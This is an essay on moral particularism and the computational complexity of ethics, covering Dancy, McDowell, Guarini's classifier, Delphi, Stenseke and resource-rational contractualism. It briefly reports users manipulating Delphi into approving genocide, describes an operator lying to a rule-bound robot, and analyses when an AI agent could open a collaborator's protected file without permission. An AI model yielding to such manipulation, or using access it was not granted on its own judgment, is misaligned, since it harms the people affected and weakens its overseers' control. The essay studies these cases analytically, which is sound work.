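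McDowell thinks we are right to expect our pupils to write 1002, but that our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, rather than on a rule that works mechanically in their heads. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object to a moral judgement because it does too, and someone who runs out of arguments and can only say "Don't you see?" may still be right.

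This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judgement without a rule must be arbitrary. It does not show that ethics lacks rules, because arithmetic also depends on the shared sense and still has rules. McDowell's claim about ethics therefore rests mainly on experience with codes of conduct, which keep turning out to cover cases that their writers would have wanted to exclude.

### Reasons that change sides

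Dancy gives a more specific reason to doubt moral principles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, where he defends the holism of reasons. This is the claim that a fact which counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. The usual reason to believe that it is red has disappeared, rather than being outweighed by a stronger one.

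He thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in people's private lives and they want to protest. Even a promise can fail to give a reason to keep it. If I promise not to keep my next three promises, it is far from clear that each of those three gives me any reason to keep it. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but this is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

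Defenders of principles usually respond by adding conditions, such as that a promise gives you a reason to act only if nobody forced you to make it and the promised act is not immoral. Dancy replies that the extra conditions are not reasons. If I promised to help you move house, my promise is a reason to turn up. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count as a reason but is not another reason to turn up. So the longer principle lists conditions that together guarantee that there is a reason to act, and Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee.

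His distinction may be sound, but a programmer can do without it. The colour example is small enough to check. Let $x$ be 1 if the thing looks red and −1 if it looks blue, and let $d$ be 1 if I have not taken the drug and −1 if I have. We want a formula that is positive when the thing is red and negative when it is blue. A weighted sum, $ax + bd + c$, would have to satisfy all of these:

- looks red, no drug: $a + b + c > 0$
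- looks blue, drug: $-a - b + c > 0$
- looks red, drug: $a - b + c < 0$
- looks blue, no drug: $-a + b + c < 0$

Adding the top two inequalities gives $2c > 0$, and adding the bottom two gives $2c < 0$, so no weights satisfy all four. However, the product $xd$ gives the right answer in all four cases, so a single multiplication captures exactly how the appearance of red changes sides, as Dancy says it does.

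The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a general form of the same objection, that reasons might vary from case to case in ways that a finite number of principles describe. Kant arguably thought so about happiness, which on his view counts in favour of an action only if it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy has answered that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents say that this depends on what goodness is, and they seem to be right, since a principle that followed from the nature of goodness would not be an accident. To conclude that ethics has no principles, Dancy must also claim that there is no end to the list of conditions under which a reason for an action becomes a reason against it, or the reverse.

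### What a learner picks up

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that the list must end. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who learns that an action breaks a promise and judges it wrong. This person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges the action right. Finally it emerges that many more people died as a result, and the person goes back to the original judgement. Facts that anyone could describe without using moral words bring about each change. Their argument against particularism runs roughly as follows:

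1. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply these words to new cases, and mostly understand one another when they do.
3. If right actions had nothing in common that one could describe without moral words, the examples would give a learner no guidance about new cases.
4. So right actions share a pattern, however complicated.
5. A statement of this pattern would be a moral principle.

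Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This guarantees a pattern of a sort, because one could imagine a table listing every possible situation in full detail with the correct verdict. But even generalists, who believe in moral principles, do not count this table as a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. No child could learn it from a few corrections either, so the argument requires a much shorter pattern.

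McDowell anticipated this line of thought in 1979. He agreed that moral teaching is remarkably sparse. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then copes with new ones. He argued that saying the pupil has extracted a universal formula from these cases does not explain this, because we would then have to explain how the pupil guessed a formula that nobody can state. He found it easier to believe that human beings are alike enough for a few examples to change what strikes them as similar.

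In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts that we acquire moral concepts from similarities between instances, but replies that people who reject principles can appeal to similarities too. He compares an experienced moral judge to a competent speaker of English, who understands "and" in both "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without tracing the two uses back to a common core. The moral judge likewise knows the range of differences that cruelty, for example, can make. Having seen it matter in one case, the judge checks whether it matters in the next, without assuming that it must. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also finds no compelling argument against the thesis that right actions have no common shape in non-moral terms.

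Judging what is right may be like judging what is funny. Children learn what is funny from examples, and friends often laugh at the same new joke, yet nobody has listed the features that all funny remarks share, beyond a tendency to amuse creatures like us. If right actions are similar, the third step of the argument needs more support, because a learner who already responds as other people do needs less guidance from the examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that people's responses can also be described without moral words, so a full description of the joke and of the brain of the person laughing would contain the pattern. That seems right, but it undermines the last step, since nobody could learn or apply a principle that included the wiring of a brain. Their argument gives good reason to think that learners pick up a pattern, but it does not show that anyone could state it.

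### Codifiable and computable

A judgement is computable if some finite mechanical procedure produces it, whether or not a person could state the procedure as principles. Exact principles are one kind of procedure, and an artificial neural network is another. Once trained, a network consists of a fixed list of numbers and arithmetic for combining them with the description of a case. A person could work out all of its answers by hand and still not know what they had in common. One could call the list of numbers a code, but not in McDowell's sense, because nobody could use it as a premise in deciding whether to miss a party.

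So even if McDowell is right that virtue is uncodifiable, a computer may still be able to give a virtuous person's answers. The same goes for the Dreyfus brothers' claim that no principles capture what an expert has learned. Some particularists make the stronger claim that no finite function leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker has objected that this leaves them with no clear idea of what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an action. The stronger claim also faces a difficulty if brains do nothing beyond computation, because some finite procedure then already produces every moral judgement that people make, including the mistaken ones. There might still be moral truths that no procedure can reach, as there are in mathematics, but then people could not reach them either.

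Dancy himself suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini, a philosopher who builds such networks, tested the suggestion on a small one, called the Moral Case Classifier. Each case is a sentence about Jack and Jill, in which one of them kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of six motives or with one of eight consequences. The network works like this:

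1. It receives the case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as eight numbers.
2. A layer of 24 "hidden" units combines the phrase with a copy of the layer's own previous state, which serves as a working memory.
3. After the last phrase, one output unit gives a number. In training, the target is 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training went much better when the network also had to classify each case before the case was complete, and some networks could learn only this way. Everything the network learned is stored in fewer than a thousand connection strengths, none of which is a moral rule.

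Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. Some cases resembled Thomson's violinist, who dies if you disconnect yourself from him. The network classified allowing someone to die to be free of an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible, in all 37 cases of each kind. Yet in the hidden layer, one of the killings he examined lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini's explanation is that killing always counts against an action and freedom from a burden always counts for it, but their strengths change between layers. To use invented numbers, freedom might count +3 and killing −2 in the hidden layer, then +2 and −3 at the output. Other tests fitted this explanation. Given only "Jack kills Jill", which he had not directly trained it on, the network answered "impermissible". When he replaced "kills"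 with a meaningless code in a case about freedom from a burden, it answered "permissible".

If Guarini is right, the network that was supposed to do without principles contains something close to them, namely features that always count in the same direction. He proposes a compromise in which the direction of a reason follows a rule that people can state, while its strength could depend on conditions that are not "surveyable". A list of conditions is surveyable if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in reasoning. For example, planning a killing in advance makes it worse in a bank robbery, but might make it less bad in a just war, where planning keeps the killing within limits. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubts whether Dancy can explain how cases come to be more or less similar.

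The evidence is thin, however, because the network learned from only a couple of dozen phrases, with labels that were mostly consistent for each phrase. A network trained on the red and blue appearances would have learned that the same appearance can count for a belief in one case and against it in another. Guarini's results therefore don't establish how reasons work outside the cases this network was trained on.

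In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a far larger attempt, which they built by training a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Its answers often changed with the details in a sensible way. It answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save your child was okay, and that killing a bear to please your child was wrong. But users soon got it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. It looks as though the network had learned that making people happy improves an action, and applied this even where it should have counted for nothing. This way of weighing considerations works for ordinary cases but fails here, much as McDowell would have predicted.

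Liwei Jiang and colleagues assessed Delphi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, presenting it as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. It generalised to new situations better than language models without its special training, but it had little awareness of other cultures and reproduced pervasive social biases. The team also experimented with combining Delphi with explicit moral constraints. Delphi is decent evidence that a finite procedure can match many ordinary judgements even when nobody can state it as principles. The team's interest in adding rules suggests that rules remain useful as a check, even if they are not enough on their own.

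A network whose answers match ours in every case we have tried may still differ from us on the next, as Wittgenstein's pupil did at 1000. The same is true of people, but on McDowell's account we can trust them to continue as we would because we share a nature and a way of life with them. We have less reason to trust a network. Delphi was trained on human writing, but it still gave the answer it did about genocide.

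### Noticing what matters

All of Guarini's cases were described in phrases that already picked out who did what and why. Outside such experiments, somebody has to pick out those facts before any rule or network can use them. McDowell's party-goer, for example, had to notice that the friend was in trouble. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that noticing is difficult even for a robot with a single trivial rule, so the difficulty isn't due only to the complexity of ethics.

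The robot stands in a room with several towers of soda cans, and it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. The operator wants it down anyway, and Briggs imagines a contest with the robot's designers:

1. The operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, and it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. Nobody has programmed it to infer what going straight would do, so it ploughs into the cans.
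2. The designers add that inference. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw or repaint things, there are many more possibilities to cover.
3. The operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot believes this and knocks it down.
4. The designers make the robot trust its own working sensors. The operator says that the owner has just given the tower away, and down it goes again.
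5. The designers make the robot stop believing the operator after any forbidden order. This defeats the trickster, but also an honest user who forgot which tower was which and can no longer explain the mistake.

The trouble over inferences is a version of the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out what an action will change, and which changes matter, without going through everything. In a story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot tries to consider all the consequences of pulling the wagon. It has just proved that the colour of the walls will not change, and is starting a proof about how the wagon's wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, instructed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still identifying thousands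 of them to ignore when its bomb explodes.

The operator's lies raise a different difficulty. Briggs suggests that before the robot stops cooperating, it should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will destroy the tower, and still wants to go ahead. The robot could ask, but the operator could lie about this too. Applying even a rule about soda cans can therefore require judging what another person knows and intends. Briggs notes that doctors face the same problem with patients who may be faking pain to obtain drugs. It also arises when a patient refuses treatment, because a clinician cannot apply the rule "respect an informed refusal" without being able to tell whether the patient has understood. Briggs concludes that machine ethics inherits the general, long-standing problems of AI, though he sees nothing that makes them insoluble in principle.

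Language models have made the frame problem much less troublesome in practice. If someone describes the towers to a current model and asks what will happen when the robot goes straight, it will usually mention the red tower, although nobody wrote it a rule about cans. It will often add that somebody should check the story about the gift. Most such models rely on a mechanism called attention. For each word that it processes, the model computes a score $s_j$ for each word $j$ in the text so far, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

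$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

With only two words, scores of 2 and 0 would give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first word would have far more influence on what the model computes next. The model repeats this step many times, and training sets the numbers that determine the scores. Unlike Dennett's last robot, the model therefore does not have to derive a thousand irrelevant consequences in order to discard them. The weights measure the influence of one word on another, not moral relevance, and irrelevant details can still sway a model's answers. But irrelevant details sway people too, and we do not usually conclude from this that people cannot tell what matters.

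Some of the difficulty has moved to whoever describes the case to the model, who has usually done much of the noticing already. The notes on the woman who refused dialysis might say only that she declined treatment and understood the consequences. A model that read them could well suggest asking her why, since much medical writing recommends it. It could not know that she had looked away when the clinician named the hospital, unless the clinician had noticed and written it down. A camera in the room would supply more facts, but the model would then have to select the relevant ones. Nor can a model tell from the words alone whether the operator owns the tower. A person could not tell either and would telephone the owner, which a program with access to a telephone could also do. These limits on a program's information do not rule out a finite procedure that would judge well if it had the facts.

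Even with perfect information, deciding which facts are relevant would still be partly an ethical decision. Whether the daughter's wishes should affect the woman's treatment, for example, is itself part of the ethical question. A model that learns from human writing which facts are relevant also learns the writers' views about what deserves attention. The doctors who withheld cancer diagnoses from patients in 1961 would have had little reason to record whether a patient wanted to know, so a model that learned from their case notes would probably not take that into account.

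## How much computation ethical problems would need

Even a finite procedure that always judged well would be useless if it took longer than anyone could wait. Suppose a charity has enough money for any combination of 30 aid projects and wants the combination that does the most good. It cannot rate the projects one by one, because their effects interact. A clinic does little good without a road to it, and two irrigation schemes that are each useful alone may together drain a river. Each project is either funded or not, so there are $2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ combinations of at least one project. A program that assessed one combination a second would need 34 years.

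Faster computers help less than one might expect, because every extra project doubles the number of combinations. With 60 projects, a program that assessed a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the same point with the ingredients at a salad bar. (The preprint prints 37 billion years for this case, which is the figure for one combination a second.)

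### P, NP and undecidable problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, $n$. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means that the steps grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The charity's problem illustrates the main classes:

- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the projects did not interact, the charity could look at each one once and fund those that do more good than harm. Twice as many projects would take twice as long.
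- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Suppose each project has a value in points, and each pair of projects earns a bonus or a penalty. "Is there a combination worth at least 500 points?" is in NP, because anyone who receives a combination can check it by adding up at most 30 values and 435 bonuses and penalties.
- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, in the sense that a polynomial method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the charity's best combination is NP-hard. This is so even if every project is worth one point and the only interactions are clashes between pairs, which cost a point each. The best score is then the size of the largest group of projects with no clashes, and finding such a group is a standard NP-hard problem.
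- An undecidable problem has no procedure that gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. If one project hands deliveries over to a computer program, the charity may want to know whether the program will ever stop sending trucks. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every possible program.

Turing argued that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The procedure would therefore be wrong about this program.

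Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. Polynomial time is also only a rough guide to what is practical. A method that takes $n^{100}$ steps for $n$ projects is polynomial, but it would need about $10^{30}$ steps for just two projects.

### Turning ethical theories into computing problems

Reynolds published an early analysis of the complexity of ethical actions in 2005, and Lindner and colleagues analysed the ethics of plans in 2020. Stenseke's article, published in a journal in 2024, is much broader. Most of the results he surveys are theorems that computer scientists proved about planning, logic, games and learning, usually without ethics in mind. The theorems are secure, but whether they apply to ethics depends on how one turns an ethical theory into a formal problem.

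Stenseke considered three ways to analyse how much computation ethical problems need, and chose to study particular problems as they are defined in each ethical theory, such as finding the action with the best outcome. He rejected treating a theory as a method for solving the problem "do what is moral", because nobody can state that problem precisely enough to analyse it. He also rejected treating several theories as rival methods for solving the same dilemma, because a dilemma described only in terms of duties gives a utilitarian nothing to calculate. He assumed that each problem has a definite start and goal, and he mostly asked for exact answers, because allowing approximate ones would require specifying how close they must be.

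Simon would have called the resulting problems well structured. Stenseke defends the simplification by arguing that real ethical problems contain at least as much information as the formal ones, so they should be at least as hard. That does not follow, because extra information can make a problem easier. If the charity learns that its 30 projects are in six regions, five in each, and interact only within a region, it can find the best combination for each region separately, which means assessing $6 \times 31 = 186$ combinations instead of a billion.

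For consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their outcomes, Stenseke starts with an agent who can ask an oracle how good any plan would be. To find the best plan from 30 possible actions, the agent needs 30 answers if it may perform only one action, 465 if it may perform up to two, and about a billion if it may perform any number, unless the values follow some pattern. The order of actions can matter too, since the road should come before the clinic. Four possible actions then make 64 plans instead of 15, and 30 actions make about $7 \times 10^{32}$.

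Without an oracle, the agent has to predict outcomes itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on other events. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday and whether the train operators are stressed. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a guaranteed error. But if the events form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the computation needed grows in proportion to the chain's length.

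Planning gets harder still when the world changes and the agent sees only part of it. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where watching one child means losing track of others. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard, though kindergartens manage because nobody expects the staff to find it. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers think it contains problems harder than any in NP.) Even finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable in general. If there is no limit on how far ahead the agent must plan, planning with partial information becomes undecidable.

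Following rules may take less computation than weighing consequences. Lindner and colleagues found that checking a plan against one deontological standard takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas checking it against a utilitarian standard is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Stenseke replies that rules take little computation only after somebody has found good ones. He illustrates this with the Golden Rule. If I only check whether I would accept an action myself, the calculation is quick, but a judge who does not want to go to prison could never send anyone there. If I check everyone else's preferences instead, two possible actions, five preferences each and eight billion people make 80 billion checks. A computer that did a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, so the hard part would be finding out what all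 those people prefer.

Programs that reason about duties in formal logic face other limits. A set of rules passes Marcus's test if people could obey them all in some possible world. For rules built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", this test is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). The test is undecidable for one richer logic that can represent who brought something about. Stenseke also reports a tractable logic of obligation and permission, but it can express much less.

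Reasoning about other people adds to the computation. If an agent keeps four models of the others, who are also modelling the agent, and follows this reasoning down four levels, it has to solve $4^4 = 256$ planning problems. A group might instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, but finding the one with the highest total benefit is NP-hard. A shared signal can help, as when drivers obey traffic lights, which is an example of a correlated equilibrium. A computer can find some correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, although finding the best one is also NP-hard in many large games.

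Having less computing power can make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to betray in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a proof that players with too little memory to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

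Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to formalise, and Stenseke analyses only one part of it, the ability to learn from experience. Suppose a learner has a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of picking a rule that errs in no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, it needs about

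$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

randomly chosen examples. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, that is 369 examples, and doubling the number of rules adds only 14. This is encouraging, but the formula leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits. If some weighted sum of the relevant considerations gives the right answer in every example, a computer can find one in polynomial time. If none does, finding the weighted sum with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. MedEthEx's training cases were of the latter kind, though with only four of them the search would have been trivial. Stenseke acknowledges that large neural networks learn far better in practice than the theory can explain. The formula also takes the labels for granted, so a learner trained on the verdicts of cruel people would need no more examples to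 become reliably cruel.

### Coherence with five elements

The search in the formal model of reflective equilibrium does not always find the best result. An older model of coherence shows why a complete search takes so much computation. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt 1998) starts with a set of elements, such as beliefs and goals. Some pairs of elements fit together and others conflict, and each of these constraints has a weight. The reasoner divides the elements into accepted and rejected. If two elements fit together, their constraint is satisfied when the reasoner accepts both or rejects both. If they conflict, it is satisfied when the reasoner accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

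The clinician's view of the woman who refused dialysis might have five elements:

1. She understands that she will probably die without dialysis.
2. The clinician should accept her refusal.
3. The clinician should keep pressing her.
4. Patients should decide about their own treatment.
5. Clinicians should prevent avoidable deaths.

Suppose that elements 1 and 2 fit with weight 2, 2 and 4 with weight 4, and 3 and 5 with weight 3. Elements 4 and 5 fit with weight 2 because both express concern for patients. Elements 2 and 3 conflict with weight 5. The weights add up to 16, but no division of the elements into accepted and rejected can satisfy everything. Anyone who accepts 2 should accept 4, therefore 5, and therefore 3, which conflicts with 2.

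Five elements allow $2^5 = 32$ divisions. The clinician has checked that the first element is true and always accepts it, which leaves 16. These are four of them:

| Accepted along with 1 | Constraints not satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 fits 5 | 14 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 3 fits 5 | 13 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 fits 2, 4 fits 5 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 2 conflicts with 3 | 11 |

The first has the highest score of all 16, so the clinician should accept her refusal. It also involves rejecting the principle that clinicians should prevent avoidable deaths. A real clinician would be more likely to qualify that principle than abandon it, but in the model an element can only be accepted or rejected.

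A program can easily try all 16 divisions. This method, exhaustive search, is the first of five listed in Metapsychology's *Coherence in Thought and Action*, a review of Thagard's later book. With 30 elements there would be over a billion divisions. A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard, since 30 names can be ordered in far more than a billion ways and anyone can alphabetize them quickly. But Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard. If every constraint is a conflict of equal weight, the problem is the same as dividing party guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible, which is known to be NP-hard. A fast method for finding the most coherent division would therefore solve the party problem quickly too.

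Methods that need less computation often do well. Suppose a program starts from any of the 16 divisions and repeatedly changes whichever single element raises the score most. It reaches the best division from ten of the starting points, but from the other six it gets stuck at the division that accepts 3 and 5, where any single change would lower the score. If it tried three random starting points and kept the best result, it would miss the best division only about 5 per cent of the time.

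The division where it gets stuck scores 12 out of a possible 14, or 86 per cent, but its recommendation is for the clinician to keep pressing. So an answer can be nearly as coherent as the best one and lead to the opposite recommendation. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time method that guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible score on problems like this. Here only the two highest-scoring divisions reach that level, and the recommendation from both is to accept the refusal. In a larger example, divisions with opposite recommendations could easily both reach it.

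Wright's *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* finds conceptual confusions in the model as an account of how people think. There is a difficulty in saying both that people find the most coherent view and that they use shortcuts because finding it is too hard. If they use shortcuts, a psychologist has to find out which ones, because different shortcuts can lead to different decisions.

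### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke "firmly" concludes from all these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because it depends on "perfect" meaning that the machine solves every instance of these formal problems exactly. The undecidable problems rule out any such machine. The NP-hard problems rule out a fast one, assuming most computer scientists are right that no fast algorithm can solve every instance of them exactly.

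A problem counts as NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the cases people actually meet may be easy. The clinician has perhaps a dozen options for the woman who refused dialysis. Any computer could compare them instantly if somebody supplied the scores, and the difficult part is deciding what the scores should be. Stenseke says that small inputs cause no trouble, and that many NP-hard problems become manageable if one feature of the input stays small. Hardness results matter more for something like the charity's choice. Even there, the trustees could do a great deal of good without proof that they had come close to the best choice. They could start with a promising combination and swap projects in and out for an afternoon. For some of Stenseke's problems, no fast method could guarantee a choice close to the best.

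The results also apply to people. If brains only compute, they face the same limits as computers, and the trustees could not compare a billion combinations in their heads either. Anyone who claims that brains do more than compute would have to show that people can reliably solve large problems of this kind, and nobody has shown this. So the results give no reason to prefer a human judge to a machine.

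Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from the halting problem that machines which infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human moral reasoning. But Turing proved only that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and deciding whether to break a promise doesn't require such a procedure. A machine that might deliberate forever can have a time limit, much as the end of an appointment limits a clinician. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve the halting problem in general either.

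Stenseke sketches a different sceptical argument, based on a theorem of Henry Rice's. Rice proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Stenseke suggests by analogy that no moral language could be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. The analogy is poor, because people also disagree about who counts as rich, and a program can still apply any definition they give it. Rice's theorem is more relevant to people who inspect programs, because it means that no test could tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves well. Designers can respond by writing programs simple enough to check.

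### What an agent can be expected to work out

Stenseke draws a more useful lesson, which he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis. It holds that moral thought and behaviour must be tractable for the agent, under a reasonable model of how that agent computes. The thesis implies that a psychological theory is probably wrong if it has people finding exact solutions to NP-hard problems whenever they decide whom to help. It also implies that an ethical theory meant to guide action should not require its followers to solve problems they cannot. The thesis may help to distinguish people who could not have worked out the right answer in time from people who did not bother.

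The philosophical part relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which also appeared in the argument about promises and accidents. If nobody can find the charity's best combination in time, the charity seems to have no duty to fund it. But "can" has two meanings here. If the best combination consists of 17 projects, the charity can fund it by signing the right 17 cheques, but it cannot find out which 17 are right. Similarly, someone at a locked safe can turn the dial to the correct numbers without being able to work out what they are.

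A utilitarian can therefore say that funding the best combination is still the right thing to do, and that we should not blame the trustees for missing it. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, and did not expect people to calculate with it each time they act. On this view, the thesis limits the advice a theory can give, but not how demanding its standard can be. This position is consistent, but the trustees still need some other way to decide when to stop looking.

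Agents can also be responsible for their own limits. A clinician who first mentions dialysis when a patient's kidneys have nearly failed has little time to think, and this may be partly the clinician's fault. Similarly, if a charity spends millions and could rent a large computer for an afternoon, "we couldn't compare every option" is a weak excuse for comparing only three. Stenseke deliberately leaves open what counts as a reasonable model of the agent, but defenders of the thesis would also have to specify whether they mean the resources an agent has or those it should have obtained.

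### Approximating an agreement

One ethical theory takes these limits into account. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, rational people with unlimited time and information would negotiate every decision. Since this is rarely possible, Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement using methods that need fewer resources. They think people already do this.

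Bringing people together to negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most computation. Simulating what each person would say takes less, and asking what would happen if everyone did the same takes less still. Applying a rule based on earlier agreements takes the least. For example, a town might forbid noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has been invited to a New Year's Eve party and is happy for it to go on late, an agent that understands the rule's purpose can see that it should make an exception.

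Levine and colleagues suggest a formula for choosing among the methods. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be how much person $i$ gains from an arrangement $x$, compared with not cooperating. They measure the mutual benefit of $x$ by multiplying everyone's gains together, following the mathematician John Nash, so an arrangement that gives someone nothing scores zero. If method $m$ leads to arrangement $x_m$ at a cost $C(m, x_m)$, the agent should choose the method that maximises the expected value of

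$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)$$

One of their examples is an AI agent that could use a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it cannot reach. With some invented numbers, the choice of method goes like this:

1. In an ordinary case, both the rule "ask before opening other people's files" and a simulated negotiation tell the agent to leave the file alone. Each of the two people gains 2, and the product is 4.
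2. In an unusual case, opening the file would save their joint project, and the collaborator would gladly consent. The simulation discovers this, and the gains are 3 and 2, with a product of 6. Following the rule gives each person only 1, with a product of 1.
3. Applying the rule costs 0.1, and simulating the negotiation costs 2.
4. If the chance of an unusual case is $p$, the rule has an expected value of $4(1-p) + p - 0.1 = 3.9 - 3p$. The simulation has an expected value of $4(1-p) + 6p - 2 = 2 + 2p$.
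5. So the agent should simulate the negotiation if $p$ is greater than 0.38.

The formula captures the sensible idea that careful thought is worth the effort when a rule is likely enough to fail. But its threshold depends on the units we choose. If we measure all the gains and costs in units a tenth of the size, every cost becomes 10 times larger and every product of two gains 100 times larger. The threshold then falls from 38 per cent to 3.8 per cent, although the case hasn't changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and a version that compared costs with something measured in the same units would avoid the problem.

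They also tested the general idea on four language models, using 120 easy cases, where the rule and the simulated negotiation gave the same answer, and 120 hard ones, where everyone would benefit from breaking a common rule. The team told the models to apply rules, simulate a negotiation, choose between these methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, or simply answer. They measured effort by how much text the models produced.

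The models were nearly perfect on the easy cases whichever instructions they were given. On the hard cases, models that applied rules wrote little and were often wrong, while models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models that chose their own method wrote an amount in between, because they tended to simulate a negotiation only on the hard cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being told to choose its own method.

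The experiment shows that models can adjust how much they deliberate to suit the case. It is weaker evidence that deliberating more improves their ethics. The team wrote the answer key and defined the correct answer in hard cases as the one a simulated negotiation would reach, so models that simulated a negotiation were bound to have an advantage. The team also says its cases do not represent the range of situations AI agents will meet, and that it has not yet established that the extra effort caused the better answers.

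Outside such small cases, it may be impossible to tell how close a method that uses little computation comes to the ideal agreement. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest joint benefit is NP-hard even in games with exact rules and known payoffs, which real negotiations lack. An agent also has to estimate how much thought a case deserves before thinking about it. *Bounded Morality* (2026) examines what makes some moral situations demand more computation than others.

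More computation does not help if the agent starts from a false belief about what people want. A doctor in 1961 deciding whether to tell a patient she had cancer could have simulated the conversation in great detail. But if he assumed that patients would rather not know, he would have concluded every time that she would agree to his silence. He could have learned more with less effort by asking a few patients beforehand.

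## What tests of language models show

A language model might recommend accepting a patient's refusal of treatment because the patient understood her choices, or because similar cases in its training texts usually end that way. The recommendation would be the same. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that only performs well may give wrong answers when a case differs from its training in a morally relevant way.

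Haas and colleagues want researchers to try to expose models' mistakes as well as collect good answers. One case they suggest involves a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A thoughtful adviser might worry about the man being both father and grandfather to the child, but one that objected to the donation as incest would be reacting to a superficial resemblance.

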